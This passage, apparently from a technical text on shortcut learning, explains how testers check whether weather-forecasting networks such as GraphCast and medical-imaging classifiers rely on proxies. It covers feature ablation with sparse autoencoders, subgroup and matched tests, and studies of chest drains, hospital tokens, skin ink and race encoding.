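The two networks differ only in the last column, and the published relevance maps give little evidence about it because they cover only heavy-rain days. Moving the storm then shows how strongly a network responds to the storm's path compared with a physical model. Suppose that turning a storm's winds away from the coast lowers the chance of heavy rain by 30 percentage points in the physical model but only 10 in the network. If deepening the storm without moving it also raises the network's forecast more than the physical model's, the network gives too much weight to depth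 and too little to the path.

With 100 storms, five depths and five positions, the network would need 2,500 runs for each lead time, which would take little computing time. The physical model would be much slower, so the tester could run it on a smaller sample. Repeating the test on several networks trained from different starting weights would show whether the result is typical, since networks with similar scores can rely on different inputs.

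A tester can use real weather to check the results of the artificial edits. Brenowitz and colleagues grouped the columns of air in their training simulations by humidity and stability, averaged the inputs in each group, and compared the network's response with the average outcome. A tester could do the same with real days, grouping them by the depth and position of the main storm. Other conditions would also differ between the groups, so this would not isolate the effect of depth. But if the network responded strongly to depth in the edited charts and not in the real ones, the tester would first suspect the edits.

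A storm's path over several days depends on the surrounding winds and pressures. To test forecasts that far ahead, a tester would have to change those as well as the storm's position, then use the physical model to find out where the storm goes. A network given only one day's chart might miss such a change even if it handles the storm's present position well.

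## Switching off features inside the network

A storm's depth is not a separate input, so changing it on the charts means editing many pressures and winds together while keeping the weather physically possible. But a network that responds to depth has to compute something like it from the charts, and an analyst may be able to find that internal quantity and change it directly. The charts stay the same, so any change in the forecast comes from the change inside the network.

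Researchers developed most methods for switching off internal features by working with language models. *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026) notes that few researchers have applied them to weather models, and the best evidence comes from two projects on a single model, GraphCast.

### From activations to features

A network's *activations* are the numbers its units output while processing a case. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, and information about one thing, such as a storm, is often spread over many units. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few *features* from a large learned set. Each feature is a fixed pattern of activation across the units.

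An experiment with a sparse autoencoder has five steps:

1. Choose a layer, run the model on many cases and record the activations there.
2. Train the autoencoder to reproduce those activations from a few features at a time.
3. Label the features by comparing where and when each one is active with something known, such as a catalogue of storms.
4. Run the model on a new case, scale one feature up or down at the chosen layer, and let the remaining layers run as usual.
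5. Do the same with control features and compare the changes in the output.

If **v** is the list of activations at one place, the autoencoder computes the feature strengths **z** and a reconstruction **v̂**:

z = TopK( W_enc (v − b) )

v̂ = W_dec z + b

Training sets the two matrices *W* and the offset *b* so that the reconstruction is close to the original. TopK keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Column *j* of *W_dec*, written *w_j*, is the pattern for feature *j*.

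The reconstruction is never perfect, so running the model on **v̂** would change the forecast even if nobody had touched a feature. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, therefore add the leftover part, **v** − **v̂**, back in after each edit. Multiplying feature *j* by *s* then comes down to

v_new = v + (s − 1) · z_j · w_j

Setting *s* to 0 switches the feature off, and setting it to 2 doubles it. If the feature has a strength of 5 and its pattern is 0.6 on one unit and 0.8 on another, switching it off subtracts 3 from the first unit and 4 from the second.

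*Steering LLMs?* (2026) points out that the features an autoencoder learns may be incomplete, so failing to find a feature for a proxy doesn't show that the model ignores the proxy. The choice of layer may matter too, since *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) found that three weather models tend to adjust large-scale patterns in their early layers and smaller ones later. One solution is to cover every layer, as *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry* (2026) did by training 48 autoencoders on an air-pollution model, one for each block of its main processor.

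### Present but unused

A network can contain information that has no effect on its output. Suppose two units in a diagnostic network have the activations

h₁ = d + p

h₂ = d − p

where *d* measures the signs of disease and *p* is a proxy. The network's score is h₁ + h₂ = 2*d*, so it ignores the proxy completely. Yet an analyst can recover the proxy exactly from h₁ − h₂ = 2*p*, and might conclude that the network relies on it.

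Removing *p* from both units leaves the score at 2*d*, correctly showing that the score does not depend on the proxy. But the analyst has to remove the whole pattern, because switching off only the first unit changes the score to *d* − *p*, which introduces a dependence on the proxy.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) likewise says that a feature's activity alone doesn't establish that it contributes to the output. It also cites earlier evidence that changing a feature can have different effects on different inputs, even the opposite of the intended effect. A single striking example is therefore not enough to establish what changing a feature does in general.

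### A hurricane feature in GraphCast

GraphCast, a weather model from DeepMind, forecasts the global weather six hours ahead, then runs on its own output to forecast further. It has 16 processing layers, which work on a mesh of 40,962 points around the globe with 512 activations at each point. MacMillan and Ouellette recorded the activations of layer 8 at six-hour intervals across 40 years of ERA5 data and trained autoencoders on them. Their main autoencoder has 4,096 features, of which at most 32 are active at any point.

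To find a feature for tropical cyclones, they used maps from 2019–2021 on which people had marked the cyclones, and tested how well each feature alone predicted the marks. The best, feature 3243, had an F1 score of 0.48. (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect detector scores 1.) The best single unit scored only 0.01, so GraphCast's information about cyclones must be spread over many units.

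The autoencoder had less of an advantage for other weather patterns. For atmospheric rivers, a single unit scored 0.30, better than one of the trained autoencoders. For atmospheric blocking, in which a high-pressure system stays in place and diverts other weather, no feature scored above about 0.1.

MacMillan and Ouellette also trained an autoencoder on a version of GraphCast with random weights. Some of the autoencoder's features still followed the daily and seasonal cycles in the weather data, but most of the strongest ones only marked particular regions of the globe. This check is necessary because features can look meaningful by accident. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders with some components frozen at random values scored about as well on interpretability as fully trained ones.

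MacMillan and Ouellette worried that the cyclone feature might simply mark places where the air's *vorticity*, or spin, exceeds some threshold. GraphCast would then have no separate representation of hurricanes, only of the high spin that accompanies them.

They multiplied the feature by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 at every step of ten-day forecasts of Hurricane Ida, starting on 28 August 2021 as the storm began to intensify rapidly. Larger factors produced stronger winds and lower central pressure. At 1.5, the storm grew to an unphysical strength. With the other factors, it kept roughly to its path and died out over land. The other tropical cyclones they tried responded similarly.

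For moderate changes, the forecast winds also stayed in balance with the pressure differences around the eye, as in a real hurricane. This doesn't prove that the edits were realistic, because GraphCast's later layers may have repaired unrealistic ones, as MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge.

The experiment is good evidence that the feature affects the strength of forecast hurricanes, though the paper doesn't report changing any other feature by the same amount. The experiment doesn't settle whether the feature simply detects vorticity, because hurricanes spin fast and strengthening a pure vorticity feature would presumably strengthen them too. The feature's three-year average map is better evidence against that explanation, because it closely matched the map of tropical cyclones, whereas a simple vorticity detector should also have marked the tracks of winter storms. Scoring the feature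 on deep winter lows alone would be a more direct test.

### A feature tied to the grid

In *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, Gu and Last used the same autoencoder to test whether a feature must represent something physical to affect the forecast. They rotated all the input weather around the globe by up to 270 degrees of longitude. Most features should move with the weather, but six stayed at the same mesh points at every rotation they tested. MacMillan and Ouellette had already noticed such *grid-locked* features. One likely reason is that some of GraphCast's mesh points have more and longer connections than others.

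Gu and Last then set one grid-locked feature to zero throughout a 48-hour forecast. They measured the error in the height at which the pressure is 500 hPa, a common test of forecasting skill. The error rose by an average of 1.50 metres, or 19 per cent, across six starting dates in 2020. Switching off an ordinary feature that covered a similar area made almost no difference. Many of the other grid-locked features, especially those active at fewer points, had smaller effects.

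An analyst who examined only the features with physical names would have missed one of the most important in the network. Gu and Last suggest that GraphCast may use coordinates or shortcuts that are meaningful only within its own architecture. That is possible, but the 19 per cent doesn't show that this feature is a shortcut in the sense of a rule that fails when conditions change.

Another, more mundane explanation is that the later layers may treat a grid-locked feature much like a constant, because it is active at the same points whatever the weather. Setting it to zero then puts the network in a state that never occurred in training. Gu and Last don't report a gentler test, which would hold the feature at its average value at each point to show whether the forecast depends on how the feature varies.

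### Weakening and strengthening storms

For features that do follow the weather, Gu and Last chose one that they associated with convection and another that they associated with vorticity in the lower atmosphere. They tested both on seven tropical cyclones that had intensified rapidly, including Ida, Haiyan and Patricia. Instead of switching a feature off entirely, they changed only the part above its normal level:

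z′ = z + (s − 1) · max( z − z_normal, 0 )

The normal level, *z_normal*, is the feature's typical strength on storm-free days at the same place and time of year. If the normal level is 2 and the storm has raised the feature to 5, then *s* = 0 returns the feature to 2 and *s* = 2 raises it to 8. Gu and Last applied this adjustment within 1,500 km of the storm's starting position at every step of a 96-hour forecast.

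Returning the convection feature to its storm-free level removed a median of 2.5 hPa of the storms' deepening, and doing the same to the vorticity feature removed 3.0 hPa. For the control features, the median was less than 0.1 hPa.

The comparison with the controls is less informative than it seems. Gu and Last picked control features that were active about as often as the convection features worldwide, but inside the storms the controls were only about 2 per cent as strong. Returning a barely active feature to normal changes almost nothing, so these controls could hardly have had an effect, whatever they represented. A fairer control would be as active inside storms as the convection features but have a different label. Gu and Last also pushed the activations by an equal amount in random directions, but only for a group of three convection features, so the single-feature results lack that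 comparison.

GraphCast tends to underpredict how much rapidly intensifying storms deepen, so Gu and Last also tried amplifying the two features. They measured the error in each storm's minimum pressure against ERA5. At the amplification strength that worked best for each storm, the convection feature reduced the error by a median of 51 per cent and the vorticity feature by 42 per cent.

However, they found those strengths by trying several on each storm and looking at the results, which a forecaster can't do. They therefore repeated the comparison, using the other six storms to choose the strength for each one. The medians below for strengths chosen in hindsight come from their results for individual storms.

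| Correction | Median error (hPa) |
|---|---|
| None | 6.40 |
| Convection feature, strength chosen in hindsight | 2.37 |
| Convection feature, strength chosen from the other storms | 7.43 |
| Vorticity feature, strength chosen in hindsight | 2.54 |
| Vorticity feature, strength chosen from the other storms | 2.54 |
| Average error of the other storms added to the forecast | 2.28 |

The convection correction was worse than making no change. Its best strength ranged from 1.25 for Haiyan to 3 for Michael, Goni and Wilma. Tripling the feature cut the error for Michael by 75 per cent but made the error for Haiyan more than five times as large.

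The vorticity correction still worked, because a strength of 3 was best or nearly best for every storm. But it did slightly worse than the simple correction in the last row, which needs no access to the inside of the network. Gu and Last note that the comparison favours the simple correction, because they fitted it only on rapidly intensifying storms and it adjusts only the reported pressure. The vorticity correction changes the whole forecast storm.

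All seven storms were also of a kind that GraphCast underpredicts, so almost any change that deepened them moderately would have reduced the error. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that GraphCast had been giving vorticity too little weight. The same change might worsen forecasts of storms that GraphCast already predicts well. ERA5 also understates the strength of these storms, with minimum pressures more than 40 hPa higher than the best measurements.

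In language models too, finding a relevant feature does not guarantee that it can be used to correct an error. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that methods of this kind could not correct a language model's errors even though its internal representations were nearly perfect.

### Labels are correlations too

The experiments support the claim that both features affect the storms GraphCast forecasts, but they don't establish that GraphCast forecasts storms by representing convection. The convection feature got its label because its activity correlates with rising air, and a correlated feature inside a network can be a proxy, just as a correlated input can.

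Rising air, spin, moisture and heavy rain occur together in a tropical cyclone, so a feature that responded to any of them might correlate with all of them. Gu and Last based their final labels on only four quantities: vorticity, humidity, rising air and wind shear. Rain was not included, so a feature that followed rain could not have received the right label and might well have been labelled as rising air.

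They checked the labels against chance by rotating the features' positions relative to the weather. On data with no real association, their procedure labelled only 2.7 per cent of features. This check protects against accidental correlations but not confounding, because the quantities in a real storm are genuinely correlated with each other.

MacMillan and Ouellette found a similar case in two GraphCast features that track the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice through the year, although the model receives no data on ice extent. They suggest that the model infers the ice from the weather. But a feature that tracked anything else that follows the polar seasons would match ice extent about as well, and they say they have shown only a correlation.

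An analyst can learn more by changing both the input and the features inside the network. Changing the rising air in the input while keeping the spin fixed would show which of the two the feature responds to. Changing the feature would then show whether the forecast depends on it. A suspected proxy, such as storm depth in the Norwegian rain network, needs both kinds of evidence.

### Race in chest X-rays

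A dispute about medical imaging centres on the difference between containing information and using it. Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray, but networks can. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On X-rays, the networks had an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99. AUC here is the chance that a network scores a random patient from a racial group higher than a random patient outside it, so guessing gives 0.5.

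Obvious confounders didn't explain the result. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses did so with an AUC of at most 0.61. Some networks still recognised race in images so degraded that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. The result may not extend to every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that race predictions from heart ultrasound were less accurate, generalised poorly between institutions and seemed to depend on confounders.

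Gichoya and colleagues warned that medical AI models can learn to recognize race from X-rays and "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different racial groups. They inferred this partly from earlier findings that diagnostic models perform unequally across those groups. But training a network to predict race shows only that X-rays contain the information, and a network trained to diagnose disease might not use it.

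One common test is to freeze a diagnostic network and train a new final layer to predict race from its internal features. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) applied this test to several networks, including two never trained on X-rays. The table gives the AUC for each group.

| Network that supplied the features | White | Asian | Black |
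|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic network trained on all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Diagnostic network trained on White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Network trained on ordinary photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Network with random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

A network trained on photographs can't have learned to recognise race in X-rays, yet it did about as well on this test as the diagnostic networks. Glocker and colleagues conclude that success on the test is necessary but not sufficient to show that a network uses race. Their argument is the same as in the example of *h₁* and *h₂*, where a new layer could read out a proxy that the original output ignored.

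They also looked at how the diagnostic network's features were arranged and saw no obvious racial pattern along the direction that separated sick patients from healthy ones. They found no strong evidence that the network used race, but some statistical tests suggested an association, and they caution that their method could miss weak effects.

One disparity also remained after matching the groups for age and disease rates. On one dataset, the network detected 72 per cent of cases of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in Black patients, compared with 78 per cent in White patients and 80 per cent in Asian patients. Errors in the diagnoses used for training could cause such a gap even if the network didn't use race.

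*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* finds that networks for analysing X-rays and images of skin and eyes encode age, race and sex, and argues that this encoding leads to unfair performance. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes checking for this link by measuring whether a model's unfairness varies with how strongly it encodes the attribute. This test is more relevant than measuring encoding alone because it includes the model's behaviour.

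Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, removed information about race from the final activations of six large pretrained models. They subtracted whatever a linear regression could predict from a patient's race, then retrained a simple classifier on the rest. They did the same for 23 other characteristics and measured the average drop in AUC across ten X-ray findings.

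| Characteristic | AUC for predicting it from the activations | Loss of diagnostic AUC after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was harder to detect in the activations than sex or race, but removing it harmed the model's diagnoses far more. An analyst therefore can't reliably judge how much a diagnosis depends on a characteristic by how easy that characteristic is to find inside the model.

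The small loss for race doesn't prove that the original classifiers ignored race, because Kim and colleagues retrained them, which has the same drawback as retraining a model without a suspect input. They also removed only linear information about race, and a small nonlinear network could still recover race from the cleaned activations with an AUC of 0.91.

The performance gap between racial groups averaged 0.069, far larger than the loss from removing race. When Kim and colleagues removed race from the six models, the gap fell only from 0.071 to 0.070. They attribute the gap mainly to differences between the groups in how common the findings are and how they appear on the X-rays.

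## Testing on data where proxy and driver come apart

A developer can check whether a model uses a proxy by scoring it on real cases in which the proxy and the driver disagree. Real cases avoid the artificial situation created by editing an X-ray or switching off an internal feature, where the network may respond to flaws in the edit. There are three common designs for such tests.

| Design | How the tester builds it | Main weakness |
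|---|---|---|
| External test | Score the model on data from another hospital, region or period, where the proxy may no longer go with the target | Many other things change too |
| Subgroup test | Split the data by whether the proxy is present, absent or reversed, and score each part | The groups may differ in other ways, and somebody has to record the proxy |
| Matched test | Compare cases that are alike in the driver but differ in the proxy | The tester has to measure the driver, and close matches may be rare |

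### Worst-group accuracy

Suppose 1,000 patients in a test set have a collapsed lung. Of these, 800 already have a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. A model finds 95 per cent of the patients with a drain and 50 per cent of those without:

(0.95 × 800 + 0.50 × 200) / 1,000 = 0.86

The model detects 86 per cent of sick patients (its sensitivity). But doctors have already diagnosed and treated the patients with drains. The other 200 patients are the ones who need the model, and it misses half of them.

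*Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the subgroup of cases where the model does worst:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of ( correct cases in g / all cases in g )

Testers usually group patients by both the target and the proxy, which gives four groups here: sick with a drain, sick without one, healthy with a drain, and healthy without one. The healthy groups matter because a model could detect every collapsed lung by labeling every patient sick.

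The lowest of several noisy measurements tends to be too low. If a model is 80 per cent accurate in each of ten groups, and the tester has 25 cases from each, the lowest-scoring group will score about 67 per cent on average by chance alone, so it is worth checking a low-scoring group on fresh cases before acting on the result.

### Pneumonia rates as a shortcut

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained the pneumonia networks that could recognise a hospital from the metal token in its X-rays. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and an Indiana University network. Pneumonia was present in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays, but in only 1.2 per cent of those from the NIH and 1.0 per cent of those from Indiana.

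The table gives results for a network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH.

| Test X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network's score of 0.931 was inflated. It did no better within either of the hospitals it had trained on than the 0.815 it scored on outside X-rays, so the fall between the two scores can't be put down to unfamiliar X-rays. About 91 per cent of the pneumonia X-rays came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20 per cent of the others. Zech and colleagues found that a rule using only the hospital, which ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, got an AUC of 0.861. Scoring each hospital separately would have exposed the problem without any outside data.

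The researchers then varied the hospitals' pneumonia rates. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital and 5 per cent with pneumonia overall, and trained a network on each group.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at the NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
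| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

This is the paper's best evidence, because the equipment and labelling methods were the same throughout. The more the rates differed, the better the network did on X-rays from the two hospitals. Its performance in Indiana seemed to get worse, but those figures are imprecise because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia.

Covering the token would not have hidden which hospital an X-ray came from. A network trained to recognise the hospital was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. On average, about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty.

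The same shortcut can exist within one hospital. A network could tell Mount Sinai's portable X-rays of ward patients from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 against 32.8 per cent). Zech and colleagues discovered afterwards that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers.

### Chest drains

The collapsed-lung example resembles a real case in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), which examined a network trained on the NIH X-rays to recognise 14 conditions. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a drain. The radiologist then labelled the test X-rays for drains and found that 80 per cent of the patients with a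 collapsed lung had one. The network's AUC for collapsed lung was 0.87 overall, but it was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

They also report that the network's alarms were correct 90 per cent of the time for cases with drains and 60 per cent for those without. This second gap is weaker evidence that the network relies on drains, because cases without drains are a quarter as common. If both figures count the same false alarms, that difference alone would lower the share of correct alarms from 90 to about 69 per cent, even if the network detected both kinds equally well.

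A difference in AUC doesn't prove that the network responded to the drain, either, because untreated collapsed lungs might have been harder to recognise. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides evidence against this explanation. In two datasets, a model's confidence that a lung had collapsed was higher when a drain was present, even for patients labelled as not having the condition. How hard a collapsed lung is to spot can't explain higher scores for patients without one.

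*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the NIH labels were taken from radiology reports without checking each image, and that some X-rays taken after treatment are still labeled positive. A drain can therefore predict the label even when the lung has recovered, so part of the 0.94 may measure agreement with wrong labels.

A developer can search for an unknown subgroup by clustering. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the collapsed-lung cases by the network's internal activations and compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17 per cent of the high-error cluster and 84 per cent of the low-error cluster, so someone comparing them would probably have noticed the difference. But on a set of bone X-rays, the method failed to separate images with metal implants from the rest.

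*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives a reason for such failures. Training encourages networks to discard irrelevant variation between images, so the activations may no longer contain the property that distinguishes the failing cases. Splitting the data by recorded attributes helps only if the dataset records that property.

### Ink beside moles

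Doctors sometimes mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before surgery. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested whether the ink affected a skin cancer network approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed the same 130 moles with and without ink, then cropped the pictures to remove the marks. Each mole served as its own control, so the driver was almost perfectly matched across the pictures.

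| Pictures | Melanomas detected, of 23 | Harmless moles flagged, of 107 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the false alarms. In a test restricted to melanomas, the ink would have appeared to help, because the network detected one more. The AUC barely fell because it measures how marked melanomas score relative to marked harmless moles, and the ink raised the scores of both. Tests for shortcuts should therefore measure errors at the threshold doctors will use, as well as the AUC.

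The model raised far fewer false alarms on the cropped pictures than on the pictures without ink, so cropping must have changed something besides the ink that affected the model, perhaps the surrounding skin or the size of the mole in the frame. The researchers raise the plausible possibility that melanomas in the training pictures had ink beside them more often than harmless moles did.

### When every sick patient comes from one source

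Early in the pandemic, many developers trained COVID-19 detectors on X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another, so the source predicted the diagnosis perfectly. A subgroup test is impossible on such data because neither source includes both infected and uninfected patients.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this design with 408 X-rays of infected patients, mostly from figures in scientific publications, and 112,120 older X-rays from the NIH. They reported that the networks lost half their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from hospitals in Spain's Valencia region. Training on the Spanish X-rays and testing on the first dataset also produced a large drop, although all the Spanish patients came from one region.

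The researchers also checked other explanations. Simpler models had the same problem. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some infected patients might have had normal-looking lungs, which no network could have flagged. But when they counted only X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, the gap remained.

Next they edited the X-rays to test suspected shortcuts. They swapped the markers that show left and right between an infected patient's X-ray and an uninfected patient's. This multiplied the odds of COVID-19 that the network gave the uninfected patient by about a million. Only four of 1,000 random patch swaps had a larger effect. However, this result comes from one pair of images.

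An external test can also miss a shortcut that works in both the training data and the external data. Networks trained to recognise a patient's sex, or whether the X-rays passed through the body from front to back, could also do so in new hospitals. If either is correlated with COVID-19 in both datasets, a detector can use it and still pass the test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of their networks' performance. However, they show that other cues were available in the new data without measuring how much of the remaining performance came from them.

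### Beer and knee X-rays

Another way to expose proxies in a dataset is to train a model on a target that the images can't plausibly reveal. In 2024, Brandon Hill, Peter Schilling and colleagues tried to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reports that the study used more than 25,000 X-rays. The networks were more accurate than they should have been, and *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* describes the accuracy for refried beans as moderate.

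According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, the networks relied on confounders such as differences in X-ray equipment and clinical site, and could also learn the year an X-ray was taken. Attempts to remove these cues were only marginally successful, because a network prevented from using one would learn another. The convection network similarly relied on upper-air temperature when humidity was removed from its inputs.

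Some of the better-than-chance accuracy may have come from the patients rather than the equipment, because age and body weight affect knees and are probably correlated with diet. In either case, anyone who claims to have found a new sign of disease in an image can check the claim the same way, by training the same network on the same images to predict something absurd. If the network does about as well, the original result deserves little confidence.

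### Tumour markers and tumour grade

The closest medical match to the storm problem is predicting tumour markers from tissue images. Laboratories test tumours for molecular markers that guide treatment, such as a mutation in the gene BRAF. Developers hope to replace some of these tests with networks that predict the marker from an image of a tissue slide. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, 2026) found that markers in the training data are strongly correlated with each other and with features such as tumour grade, which describes how abnormal the cells look. As a result, the models learn mixtures of signals instead of isolating one marker.

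For example, BRAF mutations are more common in tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign of faulty DNA repair. Clinical Lab Products, a trade magazine, reports that the models' accuracy fell substantially when researchers tested them within one subgroup, such as only MSI-positive tumours or only high-grade breast cancers.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Of 1,000 tumours, 200 have MSI, and half of these have the BRAF mutation, compared with 5 per cent of the other 800. A model that detects only MSI, but does so perfectly, has an AUC of 0.80 for the mutation across all the tumours, but 0.50 within either subgroup, which is no better than guessing.

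By contrast, a model that detected only the effects of the mutation itself would keep its AUC within each subgroup, provided those effects looked the same in both. A fall in AUC therefore indicates that the model relies on the correlated trait, MSI. The weight it gives MSI may still be appropriate, because even the best possible predictor would use MSI if it couldn't detect the mutation reliably.

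Like a storm's depth, MSI is a real property of the case and carries information about the target, and masking part of the image can't remove it. Masking tests have trouble with such features. *Mask of Truth* found this problem for glaucoma, where a network may use the right part of the eye but still rely on the wrong feature.

Whether reliance on MSI does harm depends on what the doctor already knows. If the laboratory has already tested for MSI, a model that only detects it again gives the doctor no new information. Clinical Lab Products also reports that the models had a limited advantage over clinical data. In a University of Warwick release, the researchers say these tools should not yet be treated as replacements for molecular testing.

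### Pretrained models and the medical centre

Medical classifiers can inherit shortcuts from the foundation models (large pretrained networks) they are built on, a risk that *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) also raises. One obvious candidate for such a shortcut is the medical centre a tissue slide came from. Centres stain, scan and compress their slides differently, and *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) had already studied the marks this leaves on the images.

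If a cancer type or mutation is more common at one centre, recognising the centre helps a model predict it, as it did for pneumonia at Mount Sinai. A random split hides this because it can put slides from the same centre in both the training and test sets. The tester should keep all the slides from a centre on the same side of the split, and also score each centre separately.

Finding the centre in a model's activations doesn't prove that the model uses it, just as with race in X-rays. The shortcut test that Brown and colleagues proposed in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) can help to settle the question. It uses a series of models that encode an attribute to different degrees:

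1. Give the network two outputs, one for the diagnosis and one for the attribute, such as the patient's age. Both use the same internal layers.
2. Train the shared layers with the gradient ∇L_diagnosis + λ · ∇L_attribute, where each *L* is the loss for one output. A positive λ makes the layers encode the attribute more strongly, and a negative λ makes them discard it.
3. Repeat this with many values of λ.
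4. For each network, freeze the shared layers and train a new output to predict the attribute. Its accuracy measures how strongly the layers encode the attribute.
5. Measure the difference in diagnostic performance between groups, and check whether it grows with the encoding.

If the difference grows, the model is probably using the attribute as a shortcut, but if it stays the same, something else is causing the unfairness. Brown and colleagues applied the test in radiology and dermatology and found cases where a shortcut was not responsible.

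The test changes how the model is trained, so its results describe a family of models more than the one already in use. A strongly negative λ can also damage features needed for the diagnosis, particularly when the attribute is related to the disease, as age often is. A tester should therefore discard networks whose overall accuracy has dropped sharply.

### Other reasons for a drop

A drop in performance at another hospital can have several causes besides a shortcut. When Zech and colleagues trained a network only on NIH X-rays, its AUC fell from 0.750 at the NIH to 0.695 at Mount Sinai. Recognising the hospital couldn't have helped this network, since all its training X-rays came from the NIH. But most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines used for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Mount Sinai's labels also followed a looser standard than those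 at the other two sites, counting pneumonia as present if a radiologist had mentioned it as a possibility.

A model can perform worse on new data because the data contain a larger share of hard cases, even if it does not rely on a proxy. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a hip-fracture network that detected 98.1 per cent of fractures overall but only 90.0 per cent of subtle ones. The same network would have lower sensitivity at a hospital where a larger share of fractures were subtle.

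Label quality can also vary between subgroups. On the bone X-rays, a network had an AUC of 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. A radiologist's review found that only 60 per cent of the images with that disease had originally been labelled abnormal, so the network had learned from many wrong labels.

Tissue slides have all these problems. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) lists, among other problems, differences in staining, scanners, tissue processing and patients. It also notes that laboratories define microsatellite instability by several tests, which sometimes disagree for biological reasons, so a model can score worse at a new site merely because that site uses a different test.

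Checking which cases the network gets wrong can help separate these causes. A network that relies on drains should miss collapsed lungs without them and raise false alarms on healthy lungs with them. Poorer images would probably increase errors in every group. Having the same doctors relabel a sample from both sites would show how much of the drop comes from the labels.

The tester can also make the groups comparable. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* drew the same combination of findings and labels for every demographic group, so differences in the mix of cases could not produce a gap between groups. *Slicing Through Bias* similarly compared men and women on a test set with equal shares of chest drains.

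### What to match on

Matching on the driver itself, the obvious choice in a matched test, can make even the best possible model look faulty. In the earlier linear example, the best model predicts 0.42*X* + 0.47*P*, where *X* is a noisy measurement of the driver *D*, and *P* is the proxy. Suppose a tester compares two groups of cases whose values of *P* differ by 1.

| Groups matched on | Difference in the target | Difference in the best model's prediction | Difference for a model that uses only the proxy |
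|---|---|---|---|
| The driver, D | 0 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| The measurement, X | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.80 |

When the groups have the same *D*, their average target is the same, and both models appear to respond wrongly to the proxy. When the groups have the same *X*, the one with the higher *P* has a higher average target, because *P* contains information that *X* lacks. The best model's predictions then differ between the groups by the same amount as the average target, while the proxy-only model's predictions differ by too much.

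An ideal model is right on average in any group that the tester forms from the model's own inputs, but not necessarily in groups formed from something it couldn't see. Matching on the driver is best for finding out whether a model will fail when the proxy misleads it. To find out whether the model gives the proxy too much weight, the tester should match on what the inputs reveal about the driver.

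### Deep storms that miss and shallow storms that hit

Since the Norwegian rain network has no moisture maps, the tester can match storms on the onshore wind. A matched test could go as follows:

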